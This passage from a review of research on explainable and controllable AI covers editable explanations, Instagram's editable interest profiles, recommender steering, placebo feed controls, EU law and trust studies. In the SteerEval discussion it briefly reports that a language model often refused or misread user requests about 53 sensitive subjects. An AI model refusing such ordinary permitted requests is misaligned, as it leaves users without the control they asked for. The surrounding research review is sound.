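It is also unclear whether people who understood more adjusted the recommender more effectively, or people who were getting good results learned more from experimenting. Kulesza and colleagues favour the first reading because improvement in the mental model correlated with the number of adjustments only in the taught group, so adjusting the recommender did not by itself seem to teach people how it worked. Three years later, their EluciDebug paper cites the AuPair study as showing a linear correlation between the quality of a user's mental model and the ability to control a system. The study linked control to improvement in the mental model, which is a narrower finding.

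AuPair kept the controls the same and varied what people knew about the system. More recently, *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave everyone an explanation and varied whether they could edit it. It approximated a neural network with a decision tree that people could read, and the tree matched about 97% of the network's predictions. When a user edited the tree, the software converted it back into an equivalent network.

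Chen and colleagues assigned 43 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to one of three groups. One group could only read the tree, another could edit it by hand, and the third could edit it with automatic suggestions from a tool called CoExplain. The tasks were to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease. The researchers split each dataset into two parts with different patterns, trained the network on one part, and gave participants a guideline rule derived from the other. Participants therefore started with a reason to disagree with the model.

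| Accuracy of the final model | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On data that fit the participants' guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| On data like the model's original training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |

Editing moved the model much closer to the guideline, although the size of the effect varied between tasks and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. People who could only read the explanation could not change the model, so this is evidence that having a means of correction matters separately from having an explanation.

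Editing was also associated with better understanding. In the heart disease task, people who edited by hand correctly predicted the model's output 89.2% of the time without looking at the tree, compared with 60.5% for those who could only read it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to active learning, since people tend to remember what they produce themselves. A simpler explanation is that the editors were predicting a model that now followed their own rules. One participant said she knew the rule well because she had created it. In that case, control produced understanding, whereas the argument for transparency assumes that understanding comes first.

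### Corrections that make predictions worse

In the *Editable XAI* experiment, users' manual edits lowered the model's accuracy on data like the original training data by 19 percentage points. CoExplain's suggestions, which adjusted or reorganised a user's rules to fit the data better, reduced the loss to 9 points. The loss is harmful only if the original data describes the cases the model will face better than the guideline does, and participants could not tell from the explanation whether it did. Chen and colleagues also found, in a preliminary study with 14 people, that most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones.

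Corrections can do harm even when user and designer agree on the goal. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) tested a prototype that learned to label passages in research transcripts, for example as places where a speaker was seeking information. The 74 participants could correct a label and also highlight the words or punctuation that justified the correction. The researchers compared a classifier that used only the corrected labels with one that also used the reasons. This comparison isolates the value of the reasons, unlike the later EluciDebug experiment.

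In three of the prototype's four versions, the reasons produced no significant improvement, and many did more harm than good. In the fourth, they improved the F1 score by 18% on average, but individual results ranged from a fall of 33% to a rise of 204%. This version showed how confident the classifier was in each prediction and how often it used each label. Another version showed this information and more about the classifier's logic, such as the influence of words absent from a passage, and the improvement disappeared. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that so many displays confused people.

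Even the display of label frequencies, which accurately described the classifier's behaviour, had an unintended effect. One participant felt driven to make the labels equally common and thought this had led them to favour one answer over another.

Another early prototype let people ask why a message would go to a particular folder and then edit the answer. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues describe it in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naïve Bayes Text Classification*, where they also report that corrections in their previous work had made predictions worse for some users. Users of the email prototype struggled to identify which words to adjust, which is one reason the team later recommended limiting the number of words.

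*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) identifies a problem that can arise even when users act sensibly. A good explanation often reveals patterns in the training data, some of them accidental. If a user accepts such a pattern and reinforces it, the same data count twice. Suppose the three occurrences in the hockey example had been of "Tuesday" instead of "Stanley". A user who sees "Tuesday" listed as a hockey word may decide that games must often fall on that day and drag the word's bar up. The ratio rises from 4 to 7, although her judgement is based only on the same few messages. This is a form of overfitting, in which a model follows the quirks of its training data too closely and does worse on new cases.

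Daee and colleagues propose estimating how much of a user's feedback merely repeats what the program has shown her, and inferring from the rest what she knew beforehand. In a test, 48 people judged which words mattered for predicting the sentiment of a text, and this correction made the predictions more accurate. The correction is in tension with the principle of always honouring feedback, because the model adjusts the user's judgments instead of using them as given.

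In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer studied a similar task, in which people chose the features for a sentiment classifier. They found in experiments and simulations that these choices did not improve the classifier on average and could make it overfit. EluciDebug may have done better partly because its classifier started with only ten training messages. It had little evidence about either sport, so a participant's general knowledge could add a great deal.

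### Correcting more complex models

Naive Bayes is unusually easy to correct because the designer can put a user's opinion in the smoothing term. A neural network has no single number that represents the importance of "Stanley" to hockey. One solution, used in *LIMEADE* (2020), is to translate the user's feedback into training data. The user gives feedback on the features listed in a post-hoc explanation, like those that LIME and SHAP produce. The software generates artificial examples from this feedback and retrains the original model on them.

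Feedback through explanations can still save labour with such models. Chen and colleagues estimated by simulation that it would take 148 labelled cases, or about 16 minutes of labelling, to bring the heart disease network as close to the guideline as an average of 3.4 minutes of editing with CoExplain had. As in the EluciDebug experiment, labelling caught up once there were enough labels. The simulation took its labels from the guideline rule, so it did not include the mistakes real people would make.

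Researchers have also tried the approach with generative models. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system a shared physical activity by demonstrating it and describing what they were doing. The system presented what it had learned as a narrated demonstration, and participants corrected it in the same form. Their corrections made the resulting programs 16.68% more complete on average, though the gains varied widely (standard deviation 18.52). Most participants had time for only one round.

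A correction is most useful if it also improves cases the user has not looked at. *PersonaEdit* (2026) tested this for model editing, which changes a trained model directly to match a user's answers, without using an explanation. Accuracy rose by an average of 49.58 percentage points on the questions used for the edits but by only 1.60 points on other questions about the same topics, where it fell in four of ten cases. EluciDebug avoids this limitation because the weight of a word applies to every message that contains it. This made participants' edits efficient, but a mistaken edit also affects messages the user may never check.

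## Controlling a recommendation feed through a readable profile

An email sorter leaves every message in some folder, so its user can find the mistakes, but a social media feed shows only what the software selected. Users who do not know that the software selects anything have no reason to look for a way to change the selection.

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each user whether a public story posted by a hypothetical friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five users (62.5%) believed it would, because they did not know that Facebook left anything out. These users thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Some who never saw a friend's posts had concluded that the friend did not feel close enough to share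 posts with them.

All 15 people who knew about the filtering had used at least one feed setting, such as hiding a story or sorting by date, and the six who had never used any were all unaware of it. This does not show whether awareness or use of the settings came first, because people may also discover the filter by trying out the settings.

The follow-up is more informative. During the interviews, Eslami and colleagues showed all participants which of their friends' posts Facebook had left out. Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered an email about what they had done since. Thirteen had started using feed settings for the first time, mostly to sort posts by date. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends on the site, for example by "liking" posts more selectively. These results are self-reported and lack a comparison group, but they suggest that merely learning that a filter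 exists can lead people to act.

Facebook users had only crude ways to control their feeds. Sorting by date bypassed the software's selection without correcting it, and users who liked posts more selectively had to guess how the software would respond. A full list of the factors Facebook used would not have helped much either, because there were close to 100,000 at the time.

### Legible and steerable profiles

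A more direct approach is to describe a user's interests in ordinary words and let her edit the description. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. According to the paper, the profile needs to be legible, meaning that the user can read it and judge whether it is right, and steerable, meaning that her edits measurably change what the system later delivers.

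A "not interested" button may change later recommendations without showing the user what the system had inferred about her, and a profile page may describe her well even though her edits don't affect the recommendations. EluciDebug, the message sorter, was both readable and controllable because the words on the screen were the classifier's own features. Most recommenders represent a user as a long list of numbers that nobody can read, so designers have to produce a description in words and then connect it to the recommender, and that connection can fail even if the description is good.

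Storms, Alvarado and Monteiro-Krebs (2022), in *‘Transparency is Meant for Control’ and Vice Versa*, found that users wanted both transparency and control. They held workshops in which people designed features for news recommenders, then asked users to evaluate mock-ups. They concluded that transparency without control frustrates users, and that users who have no idea how a system works remain unsure what its controls do.

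One remedy for this uncertainty is to show a control's effect in the feed itself. For *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a TikTok-style mock-up with sliders for how much each kind of data should count. The colour of an icon on each video showed which kind had contributed most. A user who gave more weight to her clicks and likes should then see more green icons. The 19 participants used a simulation, so the study is evidence of what people want from such controls but not of how the controls would affect a real feed.

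### How Instagram's editable profile works

CLEAR is the system behind Instagram's "Your Algorithm" page, where users can inspect and edit a list of interests. In the paper's example, a user finds "Reality TV" on her list, removes it and adds "Painting".

First, a language model takes a compressed record of the user's recent activity and proposes interests as short phrases. Meta trained a small model for this task. In Meta's tests, it did slightly better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first ten interests for each user but worse on the whole profile. An earlier comparison found that Gemini cost about 216 times as much to run.

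A language model can propose a plausible phrase that has little to do with what the user did. CLEAR therefore searches the user's history for events that support the phrase, such as watching videos on that subject. It drops any inferred interest with fewer than three supporting events. If the same events support two phrases, it treats the phrases as likely duplicates.

The page then displays a ranked selection of the remaining interests. When the user adds or removes one, CLEAR stores her edit separately from the inferred interests and gives it precedence until she changes it. Without this rule, the next round of inference could put "Reality TV" back on the list, because the old viewing record would still support it.

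The edit must also reach the recommender, which first retrieves a limited set of candidates from an enormous catalogue and then ranks them. Ranking cannot promote a painting video that was never retrieved, so CLEAR uses the new interest to find candidates. It searches for the word "Painting" and related phrases, and looks for videos whose numerical representations are close to that of the phrase. If the user has already watched something relevant, it also looks for videos that appeal to the same viewers.

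At the ranking stage, painting videos would normally rank below videos on subjects the user has clicked on many times. CLEAR temporarily raises the painting videos' scores and can reserve a few of the top positions for them. It also counts how many the user has recently seen and reduces the boost as the count rises, because otherwise a single edit could flood the feed with them.

### What Meta measured

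To test legibility, Meta asked 393 users to rate 7,261 of the interests on their own lists, and they rated about 88.5% as accurate. The most common reason for rejecting an interest (41% of rejections) was that the user had viewed such content without being interested in it. Another 29% of the rejected entries were passing interests. Such entries can correctly record what a user watched without matching what she wants to see, and only she can tell when that is the case.

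The accuracy figure does not account for interests missing from the list. Guo and colleagues compared inferred profiles with reference profiles written by a language model. Requiring three supporting events instead of none raised the share of retained interests that matched the reference from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of reference interests that the profile included from 46.2% to 28.7%. They also say that the list does not show everything the recommender has learned about a user. A user who finds every entry accurate may therefore still receive videos for reasons that are not listed.

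Accuracy ratings also don't show whether the recommender uses the list. Guo and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning users to five groups. The first group had the full system, and each later group had one more part switched off than the group before it. They measured whether each newly added interest got at least one matching video the same day.

| Part switched off, in order | Further loss in same-day delivery |
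|---|---|
| Higher scores for added interests | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 percentage points |
| Filters for unwanted content | No measurable change |
| Retrieval of candidates for added interests | 13.7 percentage points |
| All of these | 33.5 percentage points |

The individual losses depend on the order in which Meta switched the features off. If Meta had switched off retrieval first, fewer painting videos would have been available to boost, so the loss from switching off the boost might have been smaller. The total loss does not depend on the order, and it is good evidence that adding an interest changes what people see.

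In normal use, the average user received a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests she had just added. Some of these matches would have happened without the edit, because someone who adds "football" would probably have seen a football video anyway. If the 79.6% figure also held for the group with the full system, about 46% of new interests would have been matched with all its special components turned off. This estimate is rough because the experiment defined delivery slightly more narrowly.

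One matching video is a small effect, but other figures suggest a larger one. For 82.6% of eligible users who had added an interest, matching content made up at least 5% of recommendations. A separate AI model judged 87.2% of the sampled matches to be on topic. People liked the matching videos slightly more often than their other recommendations (11.55% against 9.90%), but they skipped them more often within three seconds and spent 10% less time on each.

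The results for removed interests are harder to interpret because Guo and colleagues report only relative changes in how often those interests reappeared. Meta compared its existing filter with a stronger version that also moved similar videos down the ranking. With the stronger version, removed interests reappeared 11.8% less often on the same day and 24.0% less often after 28 days. A fall from 50% to 44% and a fall from 5% to 4.4% are both 12% reductions, but a user who wants to stop seeing videos about dieting would experience them very differently.

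All these figures come from Meta, which built the system. Random assignment makes the experiments much stronger evidence than a survey, but Meta chose which outcomes to measure, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests without its cooperation.

### Edits that change the scores but not the order

A readable profile can also fail to influence recommendations, even when the recommender takes it as direct input. Ramos and colleagues (2024) proposed a recommender in which one language model summarises a user's past reviews as a short profile, and a second model uses the profile to predict how many stars the user would give a film. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) rebuilt the system and largely confirmed its published accuracy. They then tested whether editing the profile changed the recommendations.

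They started with a profile of someone who likes romantic comedies and rewrote it to say that her favourite genre was crime and mystery thrillers. The model scored 330 films, 110 each of romance, action and crime, with both versions. After the edit, the average predicted rating rose by 0.059 stars for romance, 0.066 for action and 0.086 for crime, differences small enough to be due to chance. Crime films moved up by an average of about 4 places out of 330. Even after the edit, romance films had a higher average predicted rating than crime films, 4.155 against 4.085.

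An invented example with three films shows why such an edit has so little effect.

| Film | Before the edit | Edit adds 0.2 to every film | Edit depends on the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.3 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Action | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Crime | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

In the third column, every score is different from before but the romance still comes first and the crime film last. Only in the last column does the crime film move to the top. In symbols, suppose the score is

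score(profile, film) = a(profile) + b(film).

The difference between the scores of two films is then b(film 1) − b(film 2). The term a(profile) cancels out, so editing the profile cannot change which film ranks higher. Edits can reorder the list only if the model has a third term that depends on the profile and the film together. Mamie and van den Bergh found that this combined term accounted for 16.1% of the variation in predicted ratings when the model was given film descriptions, and only 4.1% when it was given just the titles. The profile alone accounted for nearly half in both cases.

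They trace the problem to the training objective. The model learned to predict ratings for films that people had chosen to watch and review. People who dislike crime films rarely review them, so the data had few examples of users rating films that didn't suit their tastes, which the model needed to learn who likes what. It could predict ratings fairly well just by learning which people rate generously and which films receive high ratings. Editing the profile then mainly changed the model's estimate of how generously the user rates films.

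The usual accuracy test did not reveal this, because the model only had to order films that each user had already chosen to review. In a harder test by Mamie and van den Bergh, the model had to pick out one film a user had liked from among 99 she had never reviewed. Using film descriptions, the profile model did no better than chance. Ranking the films by popularity worked better, and a conventional model trained to rank films did best, so the same data could support personal recommendations. Mamie and van den Bergh suggest training the profile model to rank films, using examples of films that users did not choose, but they have not yet tested this.

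After a direct edit to the model's internal activity, the probability that the user preferred crime films, as measured from that activity, rose from 6% to 100%, but the crime films moved by no more than 0.2 places in the ranking. A designer who checked only the internal measurement would have wrongly concluded that the edit had changed the recommendations.

Other systems respond better to profile edits. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested recommenders that rank films with a general-purpose language model. They added a sentence to a user's profile asking for more or less of a feature, such as mystery or a dog's death, and measured the probability that a film with that feature ranked above one without it. Requests for more raised this probability for 89 of 94 features, and requests for less lowered it for 76. The average changes were small, an increase of 4.8 percentage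 points and a decrease of 2.7.

The ranking method mattered a great deal. Some recommenders turn the profile and each film's description into lists of numbers and recommend the films whose numbers are closest to the profile's. With this method, asking for less of something produced more of it on average. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a subject, even "does not want to see", brings the profile closer to films about it.

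Steering also failed when the system lacked the relevant facts. Asking to avoid films in which a dog dies had almost no effect, presumably because plot summaries seldom mention it. When Zhou and colleagues gave the model information on which films contained a sensitive subject, asking for less of that subject had about ten times the effect. They left 53 other sensitive subjects out of the main results because the language model so often refused or misread the requests. These may be the subjects users most want to keep out of their feeds.

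Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, connect a profile to a conventional recommender and report that editing the profile steers the recommendations. They first train the part that reads the profile to predict content labels, such as film genres or product colours, so that a change in the wording should shift the recommendations to match. A language model made the edits in their tests, and Zhou and colleagues, discussed above, used template sentences they had written themselves, so neither study shows how well real users would word their edits.

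### Whether users can tell that a control works

A user sees only her own feed, which changes constantly, so she cannot easily tell whether editing her profile had any effect. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in their Twitter feed were. For some participants the slider only shuffled the posts, yet they were about one point more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than people with no slider. This placebo experiment, which Springer and Whittaker cite, suggested that companies could please users with controls that do nothing.

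A larger experiment found a much weaker effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, randomly gave 762 American adults a working slider, a fake one, a button that swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two conditions was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers estimate that using the fake slider raised participants' probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%.

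The 2018 result is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that fake controls satisfy people. However, the later experiment does not show that satisfaction is a good test of a control, because the working slider hardly raised it either. Participants browsed for only 60 seconds, and nearly all saw posts on topics they had picked from a list rather than posts from their own feeds. Hsu and colleagues found a similarly small effect when they repeated the test with 123 regular Twitter users.

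A better test compares what people receive after using a control with what they would have received otherwise. Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation did this for YouTube in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting a video. Depending on the volunteer's group, the button either used one of YouTube's own controls to send the rejection or did nothing. Compared with doing nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

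A later audit reached a different conclusion about the "Not interested" button. Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to clear that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the recommendations on the topic from the home page, but had little effect on those beside a video. The accounts had much simpler histories than real people and pressed the button far more persistently, which may explain much of the difference from Mozilla's result.

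Controls help only people who use them. In the main experiment by Hsu and colleagues, about 30% of the participants who had a slider used it, compared with 60% or more of the regular Twitter users. These shares are probably higher than in everyday life, because the slider was prominent and the participants knew they were in a study. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users by Liu and his co-authors, 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed, but most of those who did know had used it. Guo and colleagues do not report what share of Instagram users edit their interests, so their results show what happens after an edit but not how many people benefit from the option.

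### Legal duties to explain and to offer a choice

European Union law partly reflects the argument for user control. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. They must name the most significant criteria, explain their relative importance and describe any options for changing the parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users switch between them directly where the content appears.

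Article 38 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things like a person's interests. A chronological feed can satisfy this rule.

Neither article requires anything like CLEAR. A company can comply with Article 27 by describing how its system works in general, without showing users what it has inferred about them. Article 38 lets users of large platforms turn profiling off, but it doesn't guarantee them a profile they can read or correct.

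Enforcement of these two articles has been limited but has had some results. In June 2025, the European Commission made commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress legally binding, including more transparency about its recommendations. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but it was hard to find and the apps did not keep the user's choice. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and the choice permanent, and Meta said it would appeal. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned other duties, including advertising records and researchers' access to data.

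The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives individuals the right to ask about their own data. As Storms and colleagues explain, companies must also provide some information in advance, usually in a privacy policy, but research has found that people often ignore these policies or cannot understand them.

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice clarified the GDPR's right to meaningful information about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The company could meet this requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result, but not by just giving her a complex formula. If a company claims that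 an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

This right covers decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. It will rarely cover the choice of the next video in a feed.

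## Whether explanations make people accept a system

People often have to decide whether to accept a system they cannot control. A patient may follow a risk score she cannot change, and a student may accept a grade that software calculated. The argument that explanations encourage acceptance is that people hesitate to rely on a system if they cannot predict what it will do or tell whether it has treated them fairly. An explanation reduces this uncertainty, which should make them trust the system more and therefore be more willing to use it.

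A person may understand a system better and trust it less because she now knows its faults. She may also follow its suggestion without trusting the system. Many experiments measure only trust or only acceptance, and a gain in one does not necessarily show a gain in the other.

### Early experiments

Some of the earliest evidence comes from *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), in which Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl studied users of MovieLens, a website that recommends films by finding people whose past ratings resemble the user's. They asked 78 users to imagine that the site had recommended a film, showed them 21 justifications, and asked after each one how likely they would be to see the film, on a scale from 1 to 7. The most persuasive justification, a simple bar chart of the ratings that similar users had given the film, scored an average of 5.25,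 compared with about 4.5 for a recommendation with no supporting information.

Several explanations scored lower than no explanation at all, including a complicated graph that also showed how similar each of the other users was. One of the most persuasive was a statement that MovieLens had predicted the user's ratings correctly 80% of the time, which gives no information about how the site works. The experiment is therefore better evidence that justifications persuade people than that they do so by making a system understandable.

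Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008) measured acceptance and trust separately in *The Effects of Transparency on Trust in and Acceptance of a Content-Based Art Recommender*. Sixty people used one of three versions of a program that suggested artworks based on their ratings of other works. One version only made suggestions, another also explained each suggestion, and the third also showed how certain the program was. People who saw the explanations accepted more suggestions but did not trust the system more. Showing certainty affected neither acceptance nor trust.

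Acceptance could rise without a rise in trust because accepting each suggestion was a small, separate decision. A user who learns that a painting shares a theme with others she liked has a reason to look at it, even if she does not trust the software. However, the experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect on trust.

Control can also raise acceptance without any explanation. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict students' results on a standardised test. Participants could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. In one of the experiments, just under half chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. About 70% chose it when they could adjust each forecast slightly, with little difference between limits of two, five and ten percentile points.

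Participants who could adjust the forecasts knew no more about the model's workings than those who could not, so understanding cannot explain the difference. People who like a program such as EluciDebug, which combined explanations with editing tools, may like it for the tools rather than the explanations. The forecast adjustments were real, unlike the placebo sliders in the feed experiments, although very small adjustments were enough.

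### Too much explanation, or none wanted

René Kizilcec (2016) varied the amount of explanation in *How Much Information?*, a field experiment with 103 students in an online course. The students graded one another's work, and an algorithm combined the grades after correcting for differences between graders. One group saw only the final grade. A second also read a paragraph about how the algorithm had calculated it, and a third saw the paragraph and their peers' original grades as well.

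Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less if they saw only the grade. The explanatory paragraph restored their trust, but also showing them the original grades removed the gain, possibly because it gave disappointed students new figures to dispute. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of explanation made no difference to trust.

Kizilcec's result suggests that whether an explanation affects trust at all depends on expectation violation, the gap between the output a user expected and the output the system gave. However, dividing the 103 students by both amount of explanation and disappointment left small groups, so the exact point at which an explanation becomes too long is uncertain.

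Many people do not want an explanation. In *Are Explanations Always Important?* (2012), the study of Google's search suggestions that Springer and Whittaker cite, Andrea Bunt, Matthew Lount and Catherine Lauzon interviewed 21 people about everyday systems whose mistakes do little harm. Most thought explanations were not worth the effort. Another 14 people kept a diary for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries. These people were already using the systems, so they had accepted them without explanations. The result is weak evidence about a system that refuses someone a loan, where a mistake does far more harm than a bad search suggestion.

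Explanations can also lower acceptance by revealing a system's uncertainty. Springer and Whittaker describe a 2011 experiment by Lim and Dey in which explanations led people to question a hypothetical system more and agree with it less, even when it was right. The effect may reverse when the system's certainty is high.

Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This does not show that explanations produced the trust, since people who already trust a system may also judge it easier to understand. A positive average can also hide opposite effects on different people. In medicine, a 2024 review of ten studies by Rosenbacke and colleagues found that explanations could either increase or decrease clinicians' trust.

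### Expectations before and after using the E-meter

Springer and Whittaker tried to find out who reacts well or badly to an explanation. Their E-meter is a web page with a text box and a gauge. As a person writes about an emotional experience, the gauge fills and turns green if the software rates the text as positive, and empties and turns red if it rates it as negative.

The gauge uses a linear model that Springer and Whittaker trained on 6,249 short diary entries by 164 people who had also rated their own moods. They kept the 600 words that best predicted the ratings, and the gauge updates whenever the writer types one of those words. The model was not very accurate. It explained a quarter of the variation in mood in entries it was not trained on, and its predictions were off by an average of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

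The researchers compared a version that showed only the gauge with one that also highlighted each word the model used, in green for positive words and in orange or red for negative ones. The model only combines the weights of words, so the highlighting was a faithful explanation, and a bad reaction to it is hard to blame on inaccuracy. Mood also suits such a test because writers know how they felt and can judge the rating themselves.

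In one experiment, Springer and Whittaker recruited 100 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded 26 because of their answers to open-ended questions. The remaining 74 first watched animations of both versions with filler text in Latin, so that they could not react to particular words. They expected the version with highlighting to be more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.24 for the gauge alone. One participant said that seeing how the system reached its answers made her think it was more reliable.

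Each participant then used both versions, half starting with the gauge alone, and wrote at least 100 words each time. Afterwards, 37 preferred the version with highlighting and 37 the version without it. Their ratings of accuracy and trust did not differ significantly between the versions. The initial advantage was small, but the result is still a reason for caution about studies that only describe a system to people and ask whether they would accept it.

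Thirteen participants found the highlighting distracting, which was one of the two main reasons people gave for preferring the gauge alone. A standard questionnaire on mental workload showed no difference between the versions, although it may have been too crude to detect brief distractions.

The other reason was a mistake about the system. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the gauge alone said that it considered the whole text instead of individual words. Both versions used the same model, which could not take context into account. Only the highlighting made this limitation visible, so people could imagine that the plain gauge was more capable. One participant rejected the highlighted version because it had marked "isolated", the word that expressed her most negative thought, as unimportant. The plain gauge would have ignored that word too, without showing her that it had.

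### Who gains confidence from an explanation

Springer and Whittaker also interviewed 12 students about the E-meter. Six saw the highlighting as they wrote, and six could reveal it afterwards by pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" They found that the same explanation could reassure one student and unsettle another.

One student who had seen only the gauge called it inaccurate and untrustworthy, and said she had no way to interpret it. Once she saw the highlighting, she worked out that the system rated individual words. She suggested that it had rated a passage about her best friend's arrest wrongly because "best friend" sounded positive.

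Another student had assumed that the E-meter compared the number of positive and negative words. When he saw the highlighting, the colours did not match the overall rating, and he told the interviewer that his "solid theory" was falling apart. He was nearly right, but had missed that words have different weights, so one strongly negative word, such as "angry", can outweigh several mildly positive ones. The highlighting showed the direction of each word's influence and some idea of its strength, but not how the words combined to produce the overall rating.

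Some students also disagreed with the model about particular words. Several were puzzled that "I" had a slightly negative weight, because they thought of it as neutral. Springer and Whittaker point out that earlier research links frequent use of "I" to depression and low mood. A correct detail can therefore lower people's confidence in a system if it contradicts what they believe.

To test this pattern quantitatively, Springer and Whittaker recruited another 41 people online and randomly assigned 23 to the gauge alone and 18 to the version with highlighting. Participants rated how positive their writing was and how positive the E-meter had judged it to be, both on seven-point scales. Springer and Whittaker measured expectation violation as the difference between the two answers. For example, a participant who rated her text 1 (strongly negative) and reported that the E-meter had given it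 a 3 had an expectation violation of 2.

Among people who saw only the gauge, expectation violation almost completely determined how accurate they thought the system was (a correlation of −0.90). With highlighting, the correlation was only −0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small group. Springer and Whittaker then fitted a regression of the form

A = b₀ + b₁V + b₂H + b₃VH.

A is the accuracy rating, V is the expectation violation, and H is 1 with highlighting and 0 without it. For a given V, highlighting changes the predicted rating by b₂ + b₃V. The change is zero at V = −b₂/b₃, which separates people whose opinion of the system falls from those whose opinion rises.

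The published table gives b₂ as −1.406 and b₃ as 1.057, which puts the crossover at 1.406 / 1.057 = 1.33 points. However, the table appears to contain an error, because two p-values don't match the ratios of their coefficients to their standard errors. The highlighting coefficient is about seven times its standard error, which should give a p-value far below the printed 0.007. The expectation violation coefficient is only about 2.9 times its standard error, yet its printed p-value is below 0.0001. Both p-values make sense if the coefficients and standard errors were swapped between the two rows. In that case b₁ is −1.406, b₂ is −1.736, and the crossover is at 1.736 / 1.057 = 1.64. The same figures appear in Springer's dissertation, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (Springer, 2019).

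The error makes little practical difference because expectation violation is measured in whole points. On either reading, highlighting lowered the predicted rating for people with a violation of 0 or 1 and raised it for those with a violation of 2 or more. The table below uses the corrected coefficients and a b₀ of 6.991.

| Expectation violation | Predicted accuracy rating, gauge alone | Predicted accuracy rating, with highlighting | Change |
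|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.3 | −1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.6 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4.2 | +1.4 |

Springer and Whittaker conclude that highlighting reassures people who think the system has gone wrong and undermines the confidence of people who think it is working. Participants' comments support this. One complained that the E-meter had treated "thrilled" as very positive in "I was not thrilled". Another, who had expected a different result from the system, thought it had rated her words "almost correctly".

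The table also fits a simpler explanation. People who see only the gauge have little to judge it by except whether its rating matches their own, so they give it high marks if it does and low marks if it doesn't. Highlighted words give people more evidence, some good and some bad, which moves both groups' marks towards the middle. If so, highlighting makes the overall rating less decisive without necessarily reassuring or upsetting anyone.

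The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers assigned the highlighting at random but measured expectation violation only after people had used the system. By then, the highlighting may have changed how participants remembered the gauge or judged their own writing. Most participants also thought the E-meter was accurate, so the evidence about badly surprised users probably comes from only a few people. Kizilcec found a similar benefit for disappointed students but no loss among satisfied ones, perhaps because his short paragraph revealed no individual errors, whereas the highlighting revealed many.

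Springer and Whittaker conclude that more transparency may make people think a highly accurate system is less accurate, because they notice its few errors, but may improve their opinion of an inaccurate one. A company interested only in adoption would then have reason to explain only its least accurate systems. The experiment did not directly test whether the effect of transparency depends on a system's accuracy, because everyone used the same model.

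A fall in confidence is not necessarily bad, either. People who saw only the gauge and agreed with its rating gave the E-meter almost the highest possible score for accuracy, although its ratings were off by an average of 16 points out of 100. A score of 5.3 may have been closer to its actual accuracy.

### Expert users and higher stakes

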